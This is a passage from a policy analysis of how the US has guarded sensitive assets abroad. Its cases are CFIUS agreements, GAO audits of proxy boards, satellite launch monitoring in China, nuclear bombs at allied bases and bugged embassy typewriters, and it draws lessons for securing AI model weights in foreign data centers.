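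The agreements have also produced results that the government would have struggled to get without them. T-Mobile's agreement required it to tell CFIUS about the unauthorized access. When the protected subsidiary's safeguards failed completely, CFIUS had enough leverage to make the foreign buyer give up its stake. It also fined two owners who were slow to sell, though the fines were small, partly because the pandemic had made it hard to find buyers.

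Some of the apparent success is due to selection. According to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the parties to seven deals abandoned them in 2025 after CFIUS either told them no safeguards would be enough or proposed safeguards they would not accept. The agreements therefore cover deals that officials already considered manageable. Costello also describes some old agreements as "zombie" agreements, meaning that the original risk has faded or other rules now deal with it. A company under such an agreement might cause no harm even if nobody monitored it. For AI hosting, this suggests that the choice of country and operator matters at least as much as the contract.

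The more serious problem is that enforcement records include only the breaches that somebody found. A company that secretly breaks its agreement without being caught has the same clean record as one that obeys it. Telling them apart would require knowing how likely monitors are to find a breach, and CFIUS has published no test of this. At the 2025 rate of visits, a breach that lasted ten months, as T-Mobile's violations did, would have roughly a one in seven chance of overlapping with an average company's inspection, and the inspectors would still have to notice it.

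CFIUS disclosed no penalties for 2025, but the reason is hard to determine. It acknowledges in its report that many instances of noncompliance do not lead to a penalty. Wiley sees a "less strident enforcement posture," while Costello expects the Trump administration to punish violations much as the Biden administration did. Companies may also have complied better in 2025, or officials may have found fewer violations because they made half as many visits. Some cases may not be public yet. In June 2023 the Treasury told GAO that CFIUS had imposed penalties that year but not yet announced them, and the T-Mobile case took three years to finish.

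In the CFIUS report for 2025, US intelligence agencies judge that foreign governments are "extremely likely" to use a range of methods to obtain critical American technologies. The report adds that countries with closer ties to the United States have also spied for this purpose. Yet none of the published penalties describes a foreign government stealing technology through a company under a mitigation agreement. The agreements may deter foreign governments, or those governments may find it easier to hack companies that have no foreign owner. They may also have succeeded without anyone noticing, or the US government may have noticed and classified the details.

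## Audits of proxy boards: whether approved directors kept foreign owners out

Audits can cover companies with no known violations, which enforcement records leave out. GAO has audited the Pentagon's proxy boards and security agreements, or the agency that supervises them, several times since 1990. It found that many approved directors did very little, and that the agency often lacked the information to notice this. None of the audits tested whether foreign owners had obtained secrets.

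### Fourteen companies

GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) is the most detailed study of how these directors behave. Fifty-four foreign-owned companies were working under voting trusts, proxy agreements or special security agreements in August 1994, and they held 657 classified contracts worth $5.4 billion. GAO examined 13 of these companies, plus an aerospace firm with a unique agreement. The auditors interviewed managers, security officers and directors, and read board minutes, visitor logs and phone bills.

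Foreign governments wholly or partly owned five of the companies GAO examined, and GAO picked the rest for the sensitivity of their work and for variety. Because the sample was not random, the results can't give a failure rate for all 54 companies. Some contracts were so secret that officials could not tell the auditors they existed.

GAO calls the approved directors "trustees," whether they are voting trustees, proxy holders or outside directors. They appeared to be actively involved in both management and security at only two of the 14 companies. At six, their monitoring ranged from limited to almost nonexistent. Trustees earned between $1,500 and $75,000 a year, usually for attending four meetings. At one proxy company, the three proxy holders met just twice a year. Only one of them sat on the board, which had not met in person for four years. The foreign parent chose the chief executive,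 and the proxy holders agreed after asking the parent about the candidate's background.

Most trustees thought their job was to make sure the company had security policies, and they did not check whether anyone followed them. When government officials suggested that the trustees at two companies do more monitoring, some trustees refused, saying that they had held important positions in government and industry and that such detailed work was not their role.

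### Why the engineers mattered more than the boardroom

Engineers at a company that makes flight controls for a bomber know how the controls work, which its directors may not. The engineers also had the most contact with the foreign parent, mostly for legitimate reasons. One company sold and serviced its parent's equipment, so its technicians needed parts and advice from the parent almost continually.

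One proxy company approved 322 requests for contact with the owner's representatives in a year, including 94 blanket requests covering multiple contacts over three months. A proxy company also logged 1,912 phone contacts in a year, or seven to eight every working day. A company under a special security agreement had 236 visits in a year, which lasted about seven days on average, so four or five were in progress on a typical day. Other companies had much less contact, and one had only 44 visits in a year.

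The rules required a trustee to approve each visit. At most companies, trustees personally approved only visits between senior managers and left engineers' visits to the company's security officer. This officer was sometimes a professional and sometimes the company's lawyer or a secretary, and often did not know enough about the technology to judge what a visitor should hear. Some agreements required employees to report afterwards what they had discussed. With few exceptions, the reports GAO read gave only the participants' names and the program's title. At three companies the only record was the form approving the visit, and most agreements required no record of phone calls.

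The security officer was also an employee of the company they monitored. At one firm, the president overruled a new safeguard that the officer had proposed. The officer complained to the outside directors, who required the safeguard and presented it to management as their own idea. An officer with less confidence in the directors might not have complained.

GAO was not looking for leaks, but it found one case of improper access. An employee of a foreign parent, who was helping with a computer system for the B-2 bomber, could see export-controlled information although the American company had not obtained the required license. At two companies, the foreign owners legally obtained unclassified technology through export licenses, although the American managers did not want to share it. One of those companies later competed for an Army contract against its owner, which used the company's own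 technology.

### Conflicts of interest

GAO found apparent conflicts of interest at four companies. At two of them, a proxy holder was also the chief executive, whose loyalty to the company can conflict with a proxy holder's duties. One received about $272,000 a year for an average of eight days' work a month in his two roles, while the stipend for a proxy holder was $50,000. The other earned about $113,000 as chief executive, compared with a stipend of $22,000.

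The man with the higher salary had also been a director of a joint venture with the foreign owners, which should have disqualified him, and he had not told the government. Officials concluded that he was ineligible, but he stayed on. When officials investigated possible violations at his company, the proxy holders cited their duty to the company and refused to allow interviews with employees without company supervision. An assistant secretary of defense decided that this refusal breached the company's agreement.

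At a third company, the lead proxy holder owned a consulting firm that had a contract with the company. The French government had a stake of about 12% in the fourth, the aerospace firm. One of the outsiders responsible for protecting the firm's secrets from that government also represented a French state-owned company in Washington.

Foreign owners had financial influence even where the trustees had no conflict of interest. One proxy company had borrowed more from its owners than it was worth. Another, which its president described as basically bankrupt, depended on loans from banks owned by the parent's government.

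At another proxy company, the foreign parent rejected the strategic plan and said it would keep objecting until the plan included more collaboration with it. Under a proxy agreement, the parent had no right to do this. In its reply to the audit, in the appendix of GAO's *Defense Industrial Security*, the Pentagon acknowledged that its own inquiry, which began with an anonymous allegation, had found "serious breaches" of this company's agreement. Inspectors were supposed to visit every six months, but until 1994 they checked much the same things as at American-owned companies, such as how the company stored its documents.

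### How the limits loosened

Special security agreements normally barred companies from the most sensitive categories of secrets, but 12 of the 33 companies with these agreements were working on at least 47 contracts that required access to them. Since June 1991 the military services had been required to justify each new contract of this kind separately, and GAO found only one justification. Officials said the other 46 contracts predated the requirement or were follow-ons to contracts that did. If so, a company that already had an exception could keep it through successive contracts without a new review.

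The conditions for visits became weaker too. An older agreement let proxy holders approve visits only for purely commercial business unrelated to classified contracts. A newer one required only that a proxy holder approve visits in advance. One Pentagon official said that the owners' lawyers treated each concession as a precedent for the next negotiation. In its formal reply, the Pentagon disputed this, saying that lawyers for a new client would not necessarily know what earlier clients had obtained. GAO pointed out that five of the 14 companies had used the same lawyer.

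Foreign owners also came to rely more on special security agreements, which were looser than the other main instruments. According to GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1990), 20 of the 48 companies (42%) under the three main instruments in November 1989 had these agreements. By August 1994 the share was 61%. The Pentagon had introduced them in 1984 because owners complained that the alternatives were too strict. Its central policy office considered them fully acceptable, but the military services wanted to use them only as a last resort. A 1989 Army memorandum said that using them meant accepting the risk of foreign influence rather than removing it.

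### The agency behind the boards

If a board is inattentive, the government can still protect the company's secrets by supervising the board closely. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) examined how well DCSA's predecessor did this. The auditors visited nine field offices and eight companies and read 27 case files, which again were not a representative sample.

The agency did not know how many companies were under protective measures. It kept central records on proxy agreements, voting trusts and special security agreements, but the records on three other types of measure were in paper files around the country. It also relied on companies to report their own foreign ties, and some of them reported very late or not at all:

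- One contractor took 21 months to report a subcontract with a foreign entity.
- A foreign national sat on another contractor's board for 15 months before GAO's auditors noticed and told the agency.
- A third contractor appointed a foreign national as its president. The agency found out nine months later, when an official saw the news on the company's website.

One company appeared to have access to classified information for at least six months after a foreign buyer took it over, with no protective measure in place, and another for two months. Officials at the first company said they had reported the purchase, so at least part of the delay came after the government knew. The rules called for the agency to suspend a company's clearance in this situation, but some field offices rarely did so if the company was cooperating. In 1990 GAO had already found that temporary safeguards meant to last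 120 days after a foreign takeover sometimes stayed in use for a year or more.

GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) covers DCSA's work with all cleared contractors, including American-owned ones, and does not assess proxy boards. In 2023 DCSA estimated that it had the resources for the required oversight of only 25–30% of cleared companies. Its industrial security staff grew from 403 in fiscal year 2024 to 479 the next year, but more than half of the new staff went to headquarters. In 2025 DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews and had 815 violations on record, most of them reported by the contractors themselves.

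DCSA officials told GAO that for every year they delayed a review, they found 1.5 to 2.5 times more security weaknesses. The agency's guidance lists foreign-owned companies that have gone more than 18 months without a review as a key risk. GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff, and participants in eight of the groups said that site visits were critical. One participant estimated that staff find 90% of problems through visits. Another recalled that when visits resumed after the pandemic, staff found that companies had left many things undone, including software patches. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that supervising a foreign data center entirely by video call would be risky.

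### No known leaks

The Pentagon's best defense was that nobody had shown a foreign owner obtaining classified information through one of these companies. In 1990, security officials from the Pentagon and the military services told GAO that they knew of no compromise under a special security agreement. In its 1995 reply, the Pentagon wrote that it had found no actual or suspected compromise of classified information, and it described two troubled proxy companies as aberrations.

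The Pentagon also pointed out that many foreign-owned companies held sensitive but unclassified technology without any approved directors, so even a passive board might improve on the usual situation. It added that security officers at companies with boards had better access to directors and senior managers than their counterparts at similar American-owned firms.

In 2005 the Pentagon rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations and partly accepted the eighth. It argued that collecting data on when foreign deals took place would not help protect secrets. GAO answered that the agency would continue to operate on "blind faith" without such information.

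The absence of known leaks is weak evidence that none occurred, because the records were so poor. If an engineer had given away a secret in one of those 1,912 phone calls or during a visit, the records would probably not have shown what the engineer said. The phone log would have shown that the call took place, and the visit report would have given the title of the program.

The thousands of contacts in GAO's evidence show that there were many opportunities to leak information, but most of the conversations were presumably about spare parts and schedules. Estimating how much leaked would have required sampling the contacts and finding out what people had discussed. GAO recommended that trustees do this after visits, which the Pentagon encouraged but did not require.

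Some foreign owners' governments had a motive to spy on American companies. *Economic Espionage*, a GAO statement to the Senate (Cooper, 1996), describes how an allied country's intelligence agency recruited agents in the late 1980s at the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms. The agents were apparently stealing technical information for a struggling company from the allied country. That company also owned an American contractor that did highly classified work under a proxy agreement.

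Neither Cooper nor the 1996 audit reports that the agency got anything through that contractor. The proxy board may have kept the agency out, or the offices in Europe may have been easier to reach. The second explanation would be bad news for AI developers, because a data center abroad is exposed in much the same way as those offices.

### What the better trustees did

In 1993 the Defense Intelligence Agency and DCSA's predecessor surveyed foreign-owned contractors. They concluded that the agreements were basically sound but trustees varied in how much they did. The most successful trustees had set up procedures to monitor security independently, while those who relied mainly on the company's managers to apply and check the controls were less successful. Neither GAO nor the Pentagon explains how the survey measured success, so the finding is best treated as the judgment of officials who knew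 these companies well.

GAO found that the more active trustees approved all visits themselves, read the reports afterwards and interviewed some of the engineers about what they had discussed. They also questioned business arrangements with the foreign parent that might harm the company, and attended business meetings more than four times a year. This was not especially burdensome, since approving visits mostly meant dealing with an occasional fax.

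The Pentagon declined to make trustees approve every visit, partly because it feared that distinguished people would turn down the job. GAO thought it better to appoint people who wanted to do the work. The Pentagon also did not carry out three more of the eight recommendations in GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996). These would have required trustees to certify their independence every year, report any financial support from the owner every year, and sign a list of specific duties that the Pentagon could enforce by making them resign.

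The Pentagon said in 1995 that it would make sure the annual reports covered financial support. It later decided this was redundant because companies already had to disclose changes in that support on another form. GAO replied that companies had often ignored that requirement.

The 1993 survey also found that most agreements did not mention any power for the Pentagon to dismiss a trustee. The Pentagon believed it had enough leverage to make the owner dismiss one. GAO was less confident, and noted that the alternative was to end a special security agreement, which would remove the company's clearance and stop all its classified work. Officials would understandably hesitate to do that over a lapse such as a director not doing the required reading.

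### A board for a foreign data center

Most of the failures these audits found came from inattention and a shortage of staff, and both would be at least as likely abroad. A board that flies in every three months to hear a presentation from the operator's managers would probably learn little. At the aerospace firm, the president chaired the security committee, set its agenda and talked mostly about business. A board overseeing a data center would need information that the operator does not control, such as access logs sent directly to an American reviewer. It would also need its own technical staff, who could interview any engineer in private.

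Ordinary conversations would matter less than they did at the defense companies. An engineer can explain a design over the phone, but someone stealing a trillion weights would have to send them over a network or carry them out on a storage device. The board could therefore concentrate on the few people who can copy the files, change the network settings or give others access. It could not ignore conversations altogether, because a phone call could still give away a password or the model's architecture.

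The developer or the home state should pay the board members, and the home state should be able to dismiss them individually. Without that power, the only response to a negligent director might be to withdraw the model, which would be as drastic as canceling a clearance. Members should not work for the operator or consult for the host state. If the operator depends on the host state for loans, the board can do little about it, so the developer should consider that dependence before signing.

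A government that allows only older or less capable models to run in a particular country might come under pressure from customers, the host state and the developer to make an exception for a newer one. To prevent exceptions from becoming routine, it could require a separate written decision for each model and publish the number it has approved. The military services, however, were already under orders to justify each contract separately, and GAO could find only one justification for the 47 exceptions.

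## Case histories: equipment and weapons guarded on foreign soil

Mitigation agreements and proxy boards protect assets inside the United States. The US government has also had to protect satellites, nuclear bombs, office machines and missiles in other countries, where its guards needed visas and its courts had no authority. These cases are legally much closer to hosting model weights abroad.

### Satellites launched from China

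American satellite makers were short of rockets after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and in 1988 the Reagan administration allowed them to use Chinese ones. Because China's rockets shared much of their design with its long-range missiles, the US government wanted to protect both the satellites and American engineers' knowledge of how to make a rocket reliable. The two governments signed a Technology Safeguards Agreement in December 1988 and a new one in February 1993, according to *China*, a report for Congress (Kan, 2001).

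A House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox later investigated how well the safeguards had worked, and its 1999 report, available on GovInfo, details the custody design. China agreed to give the United States complete control over each satellite while it was in China. No Chinese national could go near the satellite or its documents without an American escort. The American engineers could disclose only what the Chinese needed to attach the satellite to the rocket, such as its weight and power use. The manufacturer wrote a control plan and hired private guards, and the Defense Department sent monitors at the manufacturer's expense.

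An AI developer would welcome terms like these from a host state, but in practice the launch site was on a Chinese military base and the Americans there were too few and too poorly supported. A 1993 Air Force order called for two to four monitors on site at all times, but there were usually only one or two. Monitors took a three-day course, and as many as five rotated through a single launch campaign of five to eight weeks. A former official told the committee that the Air Force often picked people who were between jobs or expendable.

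The private guards answered to the manufacturer, whose local manager mainly wanted to launch on time. A manager at the satellite maker Loral repeatedly told a monitor that security was ninth on his list of priorities. Another monitor reported that some guards slept on duty or arrived drunk. In 1992 a monitor noted that the guards working for Hughes, another satellite maker, had expired visas.

The Cox committee published excerpts from the monitors' logs. During one Hughes campaign in 1992, monitors recorded problems on 20 of the first 27 days. Many were trivial, such as an inventory sheet left face up. Some later incidents were more worrying. In January 1996 a monitor found 23 unescorted Chinese nationals near a Loral satellite, and in 1998 another learned that Motorola was using a Chinese national to set up its phone, fax and data lines, including the secure ones.

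How much these lapses mattered depends on how long a spy would have needed. The Defense Department thought that someone who only looked at or photographed a satellite would learn little that was not already public. With two hours alone, an expert could examine the inside and leave no trace, and after 24 hours could learn almost everything about it. A monitor who caught an unescorted visitor after ten minutes therefore probably prevented serious harm. Guards would have much less time to stop a theft of model weights, because a thief with a 10-gigabit line could copy a one-terabyte file nine times in two hours.

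Chinese authorities could also overrule a monitor. In September 1992, Chinese staff spent three days working on equipment directly below a satellite called FREJA, with access to its underside. When the American monitor tried to watch, the Chinese commander of the launch site stopped him. Chinese officials said that the monitor was overzealous, that they could be trusted, and that they had not broken the agreement. The monitor could report this to Washington, which could threaten to cancel the launch, but there was no smaller penalty for an ordinary violation.

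Still, the monitors did some good. During a technical meeting in 1995, a monitor left the room for a minute, and a Chinese engineer immediately asked how the satellite's solar panels unfolded in orbit. The American engineer replied that he didn't think he was allowed to say. The monitor concluded that his presence probably restrained the Chinese more than it restrained the contractors. In 1996, after another monitor's complaints had brought no change, his superiors phoned Loral, and he reported that security greatly improved.

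The monitors often noticed a problem on the day it happened. Their logs went to an Air Force command that treated them as paperwork, and only two security matters reached the director of the responsible Pentagon office in 13 months. Two monitors who called that office from China found everyone away. No monitors attended three launches in 1995 and 1996. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which published its own investigation in 1999, blamed their absence on confusion over which department's licenses required monitors.

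The Cox committee found no witness who could confirm that China had obtained controlled technology through poor security at a launch site. It said such a transfer would be hard to prove, so it could not rule one out. China's rebuttal, *A Story With a Beginning, But No End* (1999), which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) republished, called this the most ridiculous part of the report and pointed to the lack of evidence. The logs show that the opportunities existed, but the committee could not tell whether anyone used them.

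### The Intelsat crash

On February 15, 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying Loral's Intelsat 708 satellite crashed into a hillside 22 seconds after liftoff. The Cox report's chapter on the crash says Chinese officials kept the Americans away from the debris for about 12 hours. The officials may have wanted to make the site safe, remove the dead or look for the satellite's encryption devices, which were meant to stop outsiders from sending it commands. Once the search began, about 200 Chinese soldiers helped carry the larger pieces, according to a memo quoted by the Senate Intelligence Committee.

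The American monitor thought his side had recovered the encryption equipment, but when Loral's engineers unpacked the debris in California, they found the encryption devices were missing. The circuit boards had been next to the fuel tanks and had most likely burned. The devices also used keys unique to that satellite, so the National Security Agency (NSA) saw no risk to other satellites. In *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, Representative John Spratt, a member of the Cox committee, dismissed the story of compromised encryption as an unfounded rumor.

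This was due more to good design than to good custody. The US government builds encryption devices on the assumption that it will eventually lose some. Another example is the American EP-3 spy plane that made an emergency landing in China after a collision in 2001. The official review, published in The Intercept's *EP-3 Damage Assessment*, judged the damage to American encryption to be low, mainly because the devices were designed with loss in mind. An AI developer can't easily design for loss in this way, because the weights are themselves the secret and each copy is as valuable as the original.

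The more serious loss came from conversations after the crash. Insurers refused to cover further launches until outside experts had reviewed China's investigation. The Chinese launch company asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to lead the review, and he recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and several other firms. They met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing without an export license or a government monitor.

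Loral set up a government security committee of the kind described above in 1991 because foreign investors owned 49% of its stock. On April 11, 1996, Loral's president told this committee that he had just approved Lim's role. An outside member, Stephen Bryen, recommended sending any report to the State Department before the Chinese saw it, and everyone seems to have agreed. But nobody recorded this as a task or told Lim. His team faxed a draft to China on May 7 and the main report three days later. In July the president incorrectly told the committee that Loral had followed Bryen's advice.

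The US government found out by luck around May 14, about three weeks after the first meeting. Robert Kovac, a Pentagon export analyst, read in the trade newspaper *Space News* that Lim had faxed the report to China. He called Loral that day to ask about a license, and officials soon ordered the companies to stop.

By then the report had reached Beijing. Chinese investigators had blamed one part of the rocket's guidance system, and the report suggested two other possibilities. Within ten days of receiving it, they were testing one of these, which turned out to be the cause. The Pentagon concluded in 1997 that the help would probably make Chinese missiles more reliable as well. The CIA had seen no significant transfer of missile technology, and Loral denied doing any harm. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that American technology had reached China's deployed long-range missiles,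 although it thought future ones might benefit. A critique of the Cox report by outside scholars (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) included a chapter disputing its claims about missile and space technology. Loral settled the case in 2002 for $20 million.

Hughes had given similar help after another Chinese rocket exploded in January 1995. A Commerce Department licensing officer cleared the company's report without consulting the Pentagon or the State Department. According to Kan, the Pentagon received the documents only in July 1998, after Congress held hearings. Having a monitor present did not always prevent such help. In 1994, Pentagon monitors approved an offer by engineers from Martin Marietta to help China with a faulty rocket motor.

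Something similar could easily happen at a foreign data center. If a model goes down overnight and thousands of customers complain, the quickest solution may be to give the operator's engineers temporary access to the restricted servers or send them a copy of the system's memory. The developer's staff would be acting in good faith, as Lim's engineers probably were. A hosting arrangement therefore needs emergency rules, agreed and practiced in advance, that include who can say no to the customer.

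### The safeguards after 1999

Congress returned satellite licensing to the State Department in March 1999. The same law requires Pentagon monitors for every foreign launch of an American satellite, and requires the Pentagon to recruit and train permanent staff for the work. The NSA must approve a separate plan for any encryption equipment. The Cox committee also wanted the Pentagon to take over site security from the manufacturers, according to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. In an excerpt published by CBS News, the committee argued that companies policing themselves have a conflict of interest and tend to put security below other goals.

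American satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets soon afterwards, so nobody learned whether the new rules would have worked there. The United States has since signed safeguards agreements with friendlier countries, including New Zealand in 2016, Brazil in 2019 and Britain in 2020. These generally restrict certain areas of the launch site to people authorized by the US government, and give American officials the right to inspect those areas. They also cover crashes; the agreement with Brazil, for example, requires the return of American debris without anyone studying or photographing it.

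Agreements like these would be a good starting point for a data center. A host government could accept an American-controlled hall, guarantee inspectors' visas and promise to return or destroy failed disks without examining them. But the host would have to be willing, and Brazil's Congress blocked an earlier version of its agreement, signed in 2000, largely because members thought it gave away sovereignty over a Brazilian base. Launch sites are also easier to supervise than data centers, because a satellite stays for a couple of months and a model may run for years.

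### Nuclear bombs at allied bases

The United States has kept nuclear weapons in Europe since the 1950s, some of them for use by allied aircraft. DW's *Unsafe Nuclear Sites* reports that the bombs now sit in underground vaults, and that the US Air Force controls those at host-country bases in peacetime. In a war, the Americans would hand them to the host's air force, but only on orders from the top of the US government.

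Early custody of American nuclear weapons at European bases was informal. In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At one base they saw allied fighter planes on the runway, loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready to take off. Agnew later recalled that the only American safeguard was one young soldier with a rifle and eight rounds of ammunition. The soldier could hardly have stopped the pilots if they had decided to leave or their government had ordered them to.

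In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, now called permissive action links, for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. Weapons laboratories were already working on these locks, which keep a bomb from arming unless someone enters the right code. American commanders hold the code elsewhere, so the people at the base do not have it until the president authorizes its release.

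A guard has to be on site, so the host state can outnumber him, arrest him, cut off his food or refuse his replacement a visa. He may also panic or take a bribe. A lock of this kind doesn't have these weaknesses, because its code is in another country and nobody in the building can open it, even at gunpoint. If communications fail, the bomb stays locked, whereas a guard who loses contact has to decide for himself what to do.

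The bombs still need guards, however, because a lock cannot detect an intruder or raise an alarm. The lock also only prevents someone from using the bomb. A thief with enough time could still take it apart, study the design and recover the nuclear material.

For AI weights, the closest equivalent to the lock on a bomb is encryption with the key held in the home country. An encrypted file is in one respect safer than a locked bomb, because a thief can learn almost nothing from it without the key. But a bomb can deter an enemy for 30 years while locked, whereas a model's weights have to be decrypted whenever it answers a question.

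### The 2008 review and the Turkish coup

Problems with guards and fences persisted despite the locks. In August 2007 the U.S. Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads across the United States and lost track of them for 36 hours. It then reviewed its nuclear policies and procedures, including those at the bases in Europe. *Air Force conducts nuclear policy and procedures review* (U.S. Air Force, 2008), the public summary, described nuclear safety and security as sound but said that attention to the mission had declined since the Cold War.

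FAS obtained the full version that June and published the details in *"Most" Nuclear Weapon Sites In Europe Do Not Meet US Security Requirements*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When It Rains* confirmed from the text that most sites needed significant additional resources to meet the Pentagon's standards. Stars and Stripes' *Air Force investigators* reported that fences, lighting and security systems needed repair at several sites. At some sites, the host country relied on conscripts with as little as nine months of military experience. Time reported that there were about 350 American bombs in Europe and that short rotations often left the sites understaffed.

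The review also praised the American team for its motivation and its strong sense of teamwork with its hosts, in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk's *NATO Nukes Not Secure* (2008). Good relations are valuable, but they may also make a custodian reluctant to complain about security problems such as a host's broken fence.

No theft of an American nuclear weapon from an allied base is publicly known. This is stronger evidence than a proxy board's clean record, because the Air Force can count its bombs and would search intensively for a missing one. The 36-hour mistake suggests how quickly the Air Force might notice a loss. That mistake happened on bases in the United States, under American law, so foreign soil was not the only source of danger.

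The arrangement's hardest known test came in Turkey, during the attempted coup of July 2016. Turkish authorities closed the airspace around Incirlik, an air base where the United States was thought to keep about 50 nuclear bombs, cut off the base's outside electricity, and arrested its Turkish commander on suspicion of helping the plotters. The Americans relied on generators for about a week. There is no public sign that anyone tried to take the bombs, so the coup did not test the vaults or locks.

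Incirlik shows how quickly an ally can isolate a site, even when it has no dispute with the country using it. The American guards were still at their posts, but their supplies and their route out depended on a government that was arresting its own officers. Like the base, a data center would have generators, but these might make matters worse by keeping the decrypted weights in memory throughout a siege. A developer worried about this could set the servers to erase their keys if they lost contact with home for more than a few minutes, but any longer network outage would then take down the service.

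### The typewriters in Moscow

The Soviets bugged typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow, even though US Marines guarded the building and Soviet police could not legally enter it. The embassy had diplomatic protection, which no commercial data center has.

Starting in 1976, the KGB hid listening devices in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters at the U.S. embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1984* (2024). Each device detected which letters a typist pressed and sent them by radio in short bursts to a nearby listening post. The signal was slightly ambiguous, but the Soviets could recover the text by working out the most probable letters, according to the Crypto Museum. They could also control the devices from outside, which presumably let them turn the bugs off when inspectors arrived.

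Encryption did not protect the text, because the bug recorded it before anyone encrypted it. Someone who controls the servers in a data center might similarly try to read the weights while the chips are using them.

The Americans found the bugs because of a tip from the French, who had discovered a similar device in a teleprinter at their own embassy. The NSA then shipped 11 tons of equipment from the Moscow embassy to the United States and examined it there. It found the first typewriter bug on July 23, 1984, about eight years after the KGB began installing them. Maneki's *Learning from the Enemy*, the NSA's official history, covers the case.

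The damage is still unclear. *Learning from the Enemy* quotes a CBS report in which one official said that no one knew for sure how many secrets the Soviets had obtained, or which ones. A bugged typewriter could have revealed anything from a routine memo to a highly classified document, depending on who used it. A better record of each machine's users would have narrowed the possibilities, but the Americans still could not have learned from it what the Soviets had received.

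Finding the bugs meant taking the typewriters somewhere the host state had no access and looking inside. An inventory would have missed the bugs, because all 16 typewriters were where they should have been. For a foreign data center, the equivalent would be pulling a few servers at random every few months, replacing them and having specialists at home dismantle the originals. This would be expensive and would detect only hardware tampering, but it is one of the few checks that do not rely on equipment the host could have altered.

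### Checking weapons given to allies

Once the United States sells or donates a weapon, the recipient owns and guards it. The United States mainly wants to keep it from reaching anyone else. For the most sensitive exports, such as Stinger and Javelin missiles, the Pentagon records serial numbers and sends officials, usually once a year, to check them against the recipient's stocks. The officials also inspect the storage sites.

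Weapons sent abroad can be tracked only if someone records their serial numbers. In 2009 GAO reported on 242,000 rifles and other weapons that the United States had bought and sent to Afghan forces between December 2004 and June 2008. The Pentagon lacked complete records for about 87,000 of them, or 36%. It had no serial numbers for about 46,000 and had lost track of the other 41,000. Most may have been with the soldiers meant to have them, but nobody could check.

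War makes the checks much harder. In January 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the United States had sent Ukraine $1.7 billion worth of closely tracked weapons, and that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of them, or 59%, as of June 2023. American officials could not safely visit the front, so the Pentagon had started to let Ukrainian forces report serial numbers themselves. An overdue inventory does not mean that weapons are missing, and the inspector general did not try to determine whether anyone had diverted them.

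Self-reporting was a reasonable compromise because Ukraine badly needed the weapons and wanted more of them. A host state that wants the next AI model has a similar reason to be honest. But while Ukraine could prove that it still had a missile by scanning its serial number, a similar check cannot show that a data center hasn't copied a file.

### How long it took to notice

The table lists some of the failures in these cases and roughly how long the US government, or the part of it responsible for security, took to discover them.

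| What went wrong | Detection lag | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| American firms advised China after the 1996 rocket crash | About three weeks | An analyst read a trade newspaper |
| Hughes advised China after the 1995 explosion | About three years for the Pentagon | Congress held hearings |
| One soldier guarded nuclear bombs on allied planes | Unknown, possibly years | Members of Congress visited |
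| The KGB bugged American typewriters | Eight years | The French passed on a tip |
| The Pentagon lost track of weapons in Afghanistan | Up to about four years | GAO audited the records |

In each of these cases, outsiders discovered what the people guarding the asset had missed or become used to. The launch monitors are a partial exception, since they recorded many smaller problems on the same day, but they struggled to get anyone in Washington to act.

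Even the shortest delay in discovery was too long to protect the secret. The advice reached China a week before Kovac opened his newspaper, and he could only stop a third round of meetings. A late discovery does much less harm when the asset is still in place. Congress may have found the lone soldier years late, but the bombs were all there and the government could still add locks in time.

The main difference between physical objects and secrets is that an owner can count a stock of bombs or missiles to find out whether any are missing, and may then be able to recover them. When a secret is copied, nothing goes missing, so the owner has to look for the effects. The Senate Intelligence Committee expected that any American contribution to Chinese missiles might take years to become apparent, if it ever did, and would be hard to distinguish from China's own progress or help from other countries.

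Model weights fall somewhere between equipment and ideas. Counting copies at the data center proves very little, but a terabyte is much harder to carry away than an idea, so an owner who can measure all the traffic and control all the disks still has something to count. A stolen model may be more like a truckload of documents, which a guard at the gate has some chance of noticing if he works for the owner and there is only one gate.

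### The bias in famous failures

These cases are well known because something went wrong. Historians don't write about embassy typewriters that worked normally, and Congress rarely takes an interest in launch campaigns with good security. A failure rate for foreign custody estimated from these cases would therefore be much too high.

The record is also biased in the other direction because, as with the CFIUS penalties, it omits failures that nobody noticed. The Moscow typewriter bugs are famous because the French noticed a similar one. If they had not, the typewriters might have gone on transmitting until the embassy replaced them, and the embassy would count as a success. It is impossible to say which bias is larger without knowing how many of the sites with no known breach were secure.

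These cases are better evidence of how custody fails than of how often it fails. One clear example is enough to show that a host commander can turn a monitor away, or that a bug can go undetected for years in a guarded building. A single success is weaker evidence that safeguards work, because it may be due more to the host's restraint than to the safeguards, as at Incirlik.

The monitors' logs and the weapons audits are less distorted than the other evidence because they cover ordinary days and ordinary stocks. They also show the worst record of routine work, with problems on most days in the first four weeks of one launch campaign and overdue inventories for more than half of a huge arms shipment by value. Most of those problems probably did no harm, because with a satellite or a missile there was usually time to close an open window or find missing paperwork.

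## Case histories: data and cloud services run by trusted intermediaries

Data is a closer analogy for model weights than bombs or typewriters. Governments and companies have often put an intermediary between sensitive data and a party they did not trust with it. The intermediary might be a cleared employee, a local telecom company or a center staffed by vetted inspectors. Most of the known arrangements had a weak point, which usually differed from case to case.

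### Competence: the Pentagon's digital escorts

The Defense Department requires anyone who works with its most sensitive unclassified data to be an American citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft sells the department cloud computing but relies on a global workforce to maintain it, including engineers in China. In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, revealed that since about 2016 Microsoft had reconciled this workforce with the rule by using "digital escorts," Americans with security clearances who entered commands on behalf of foreign engineers.

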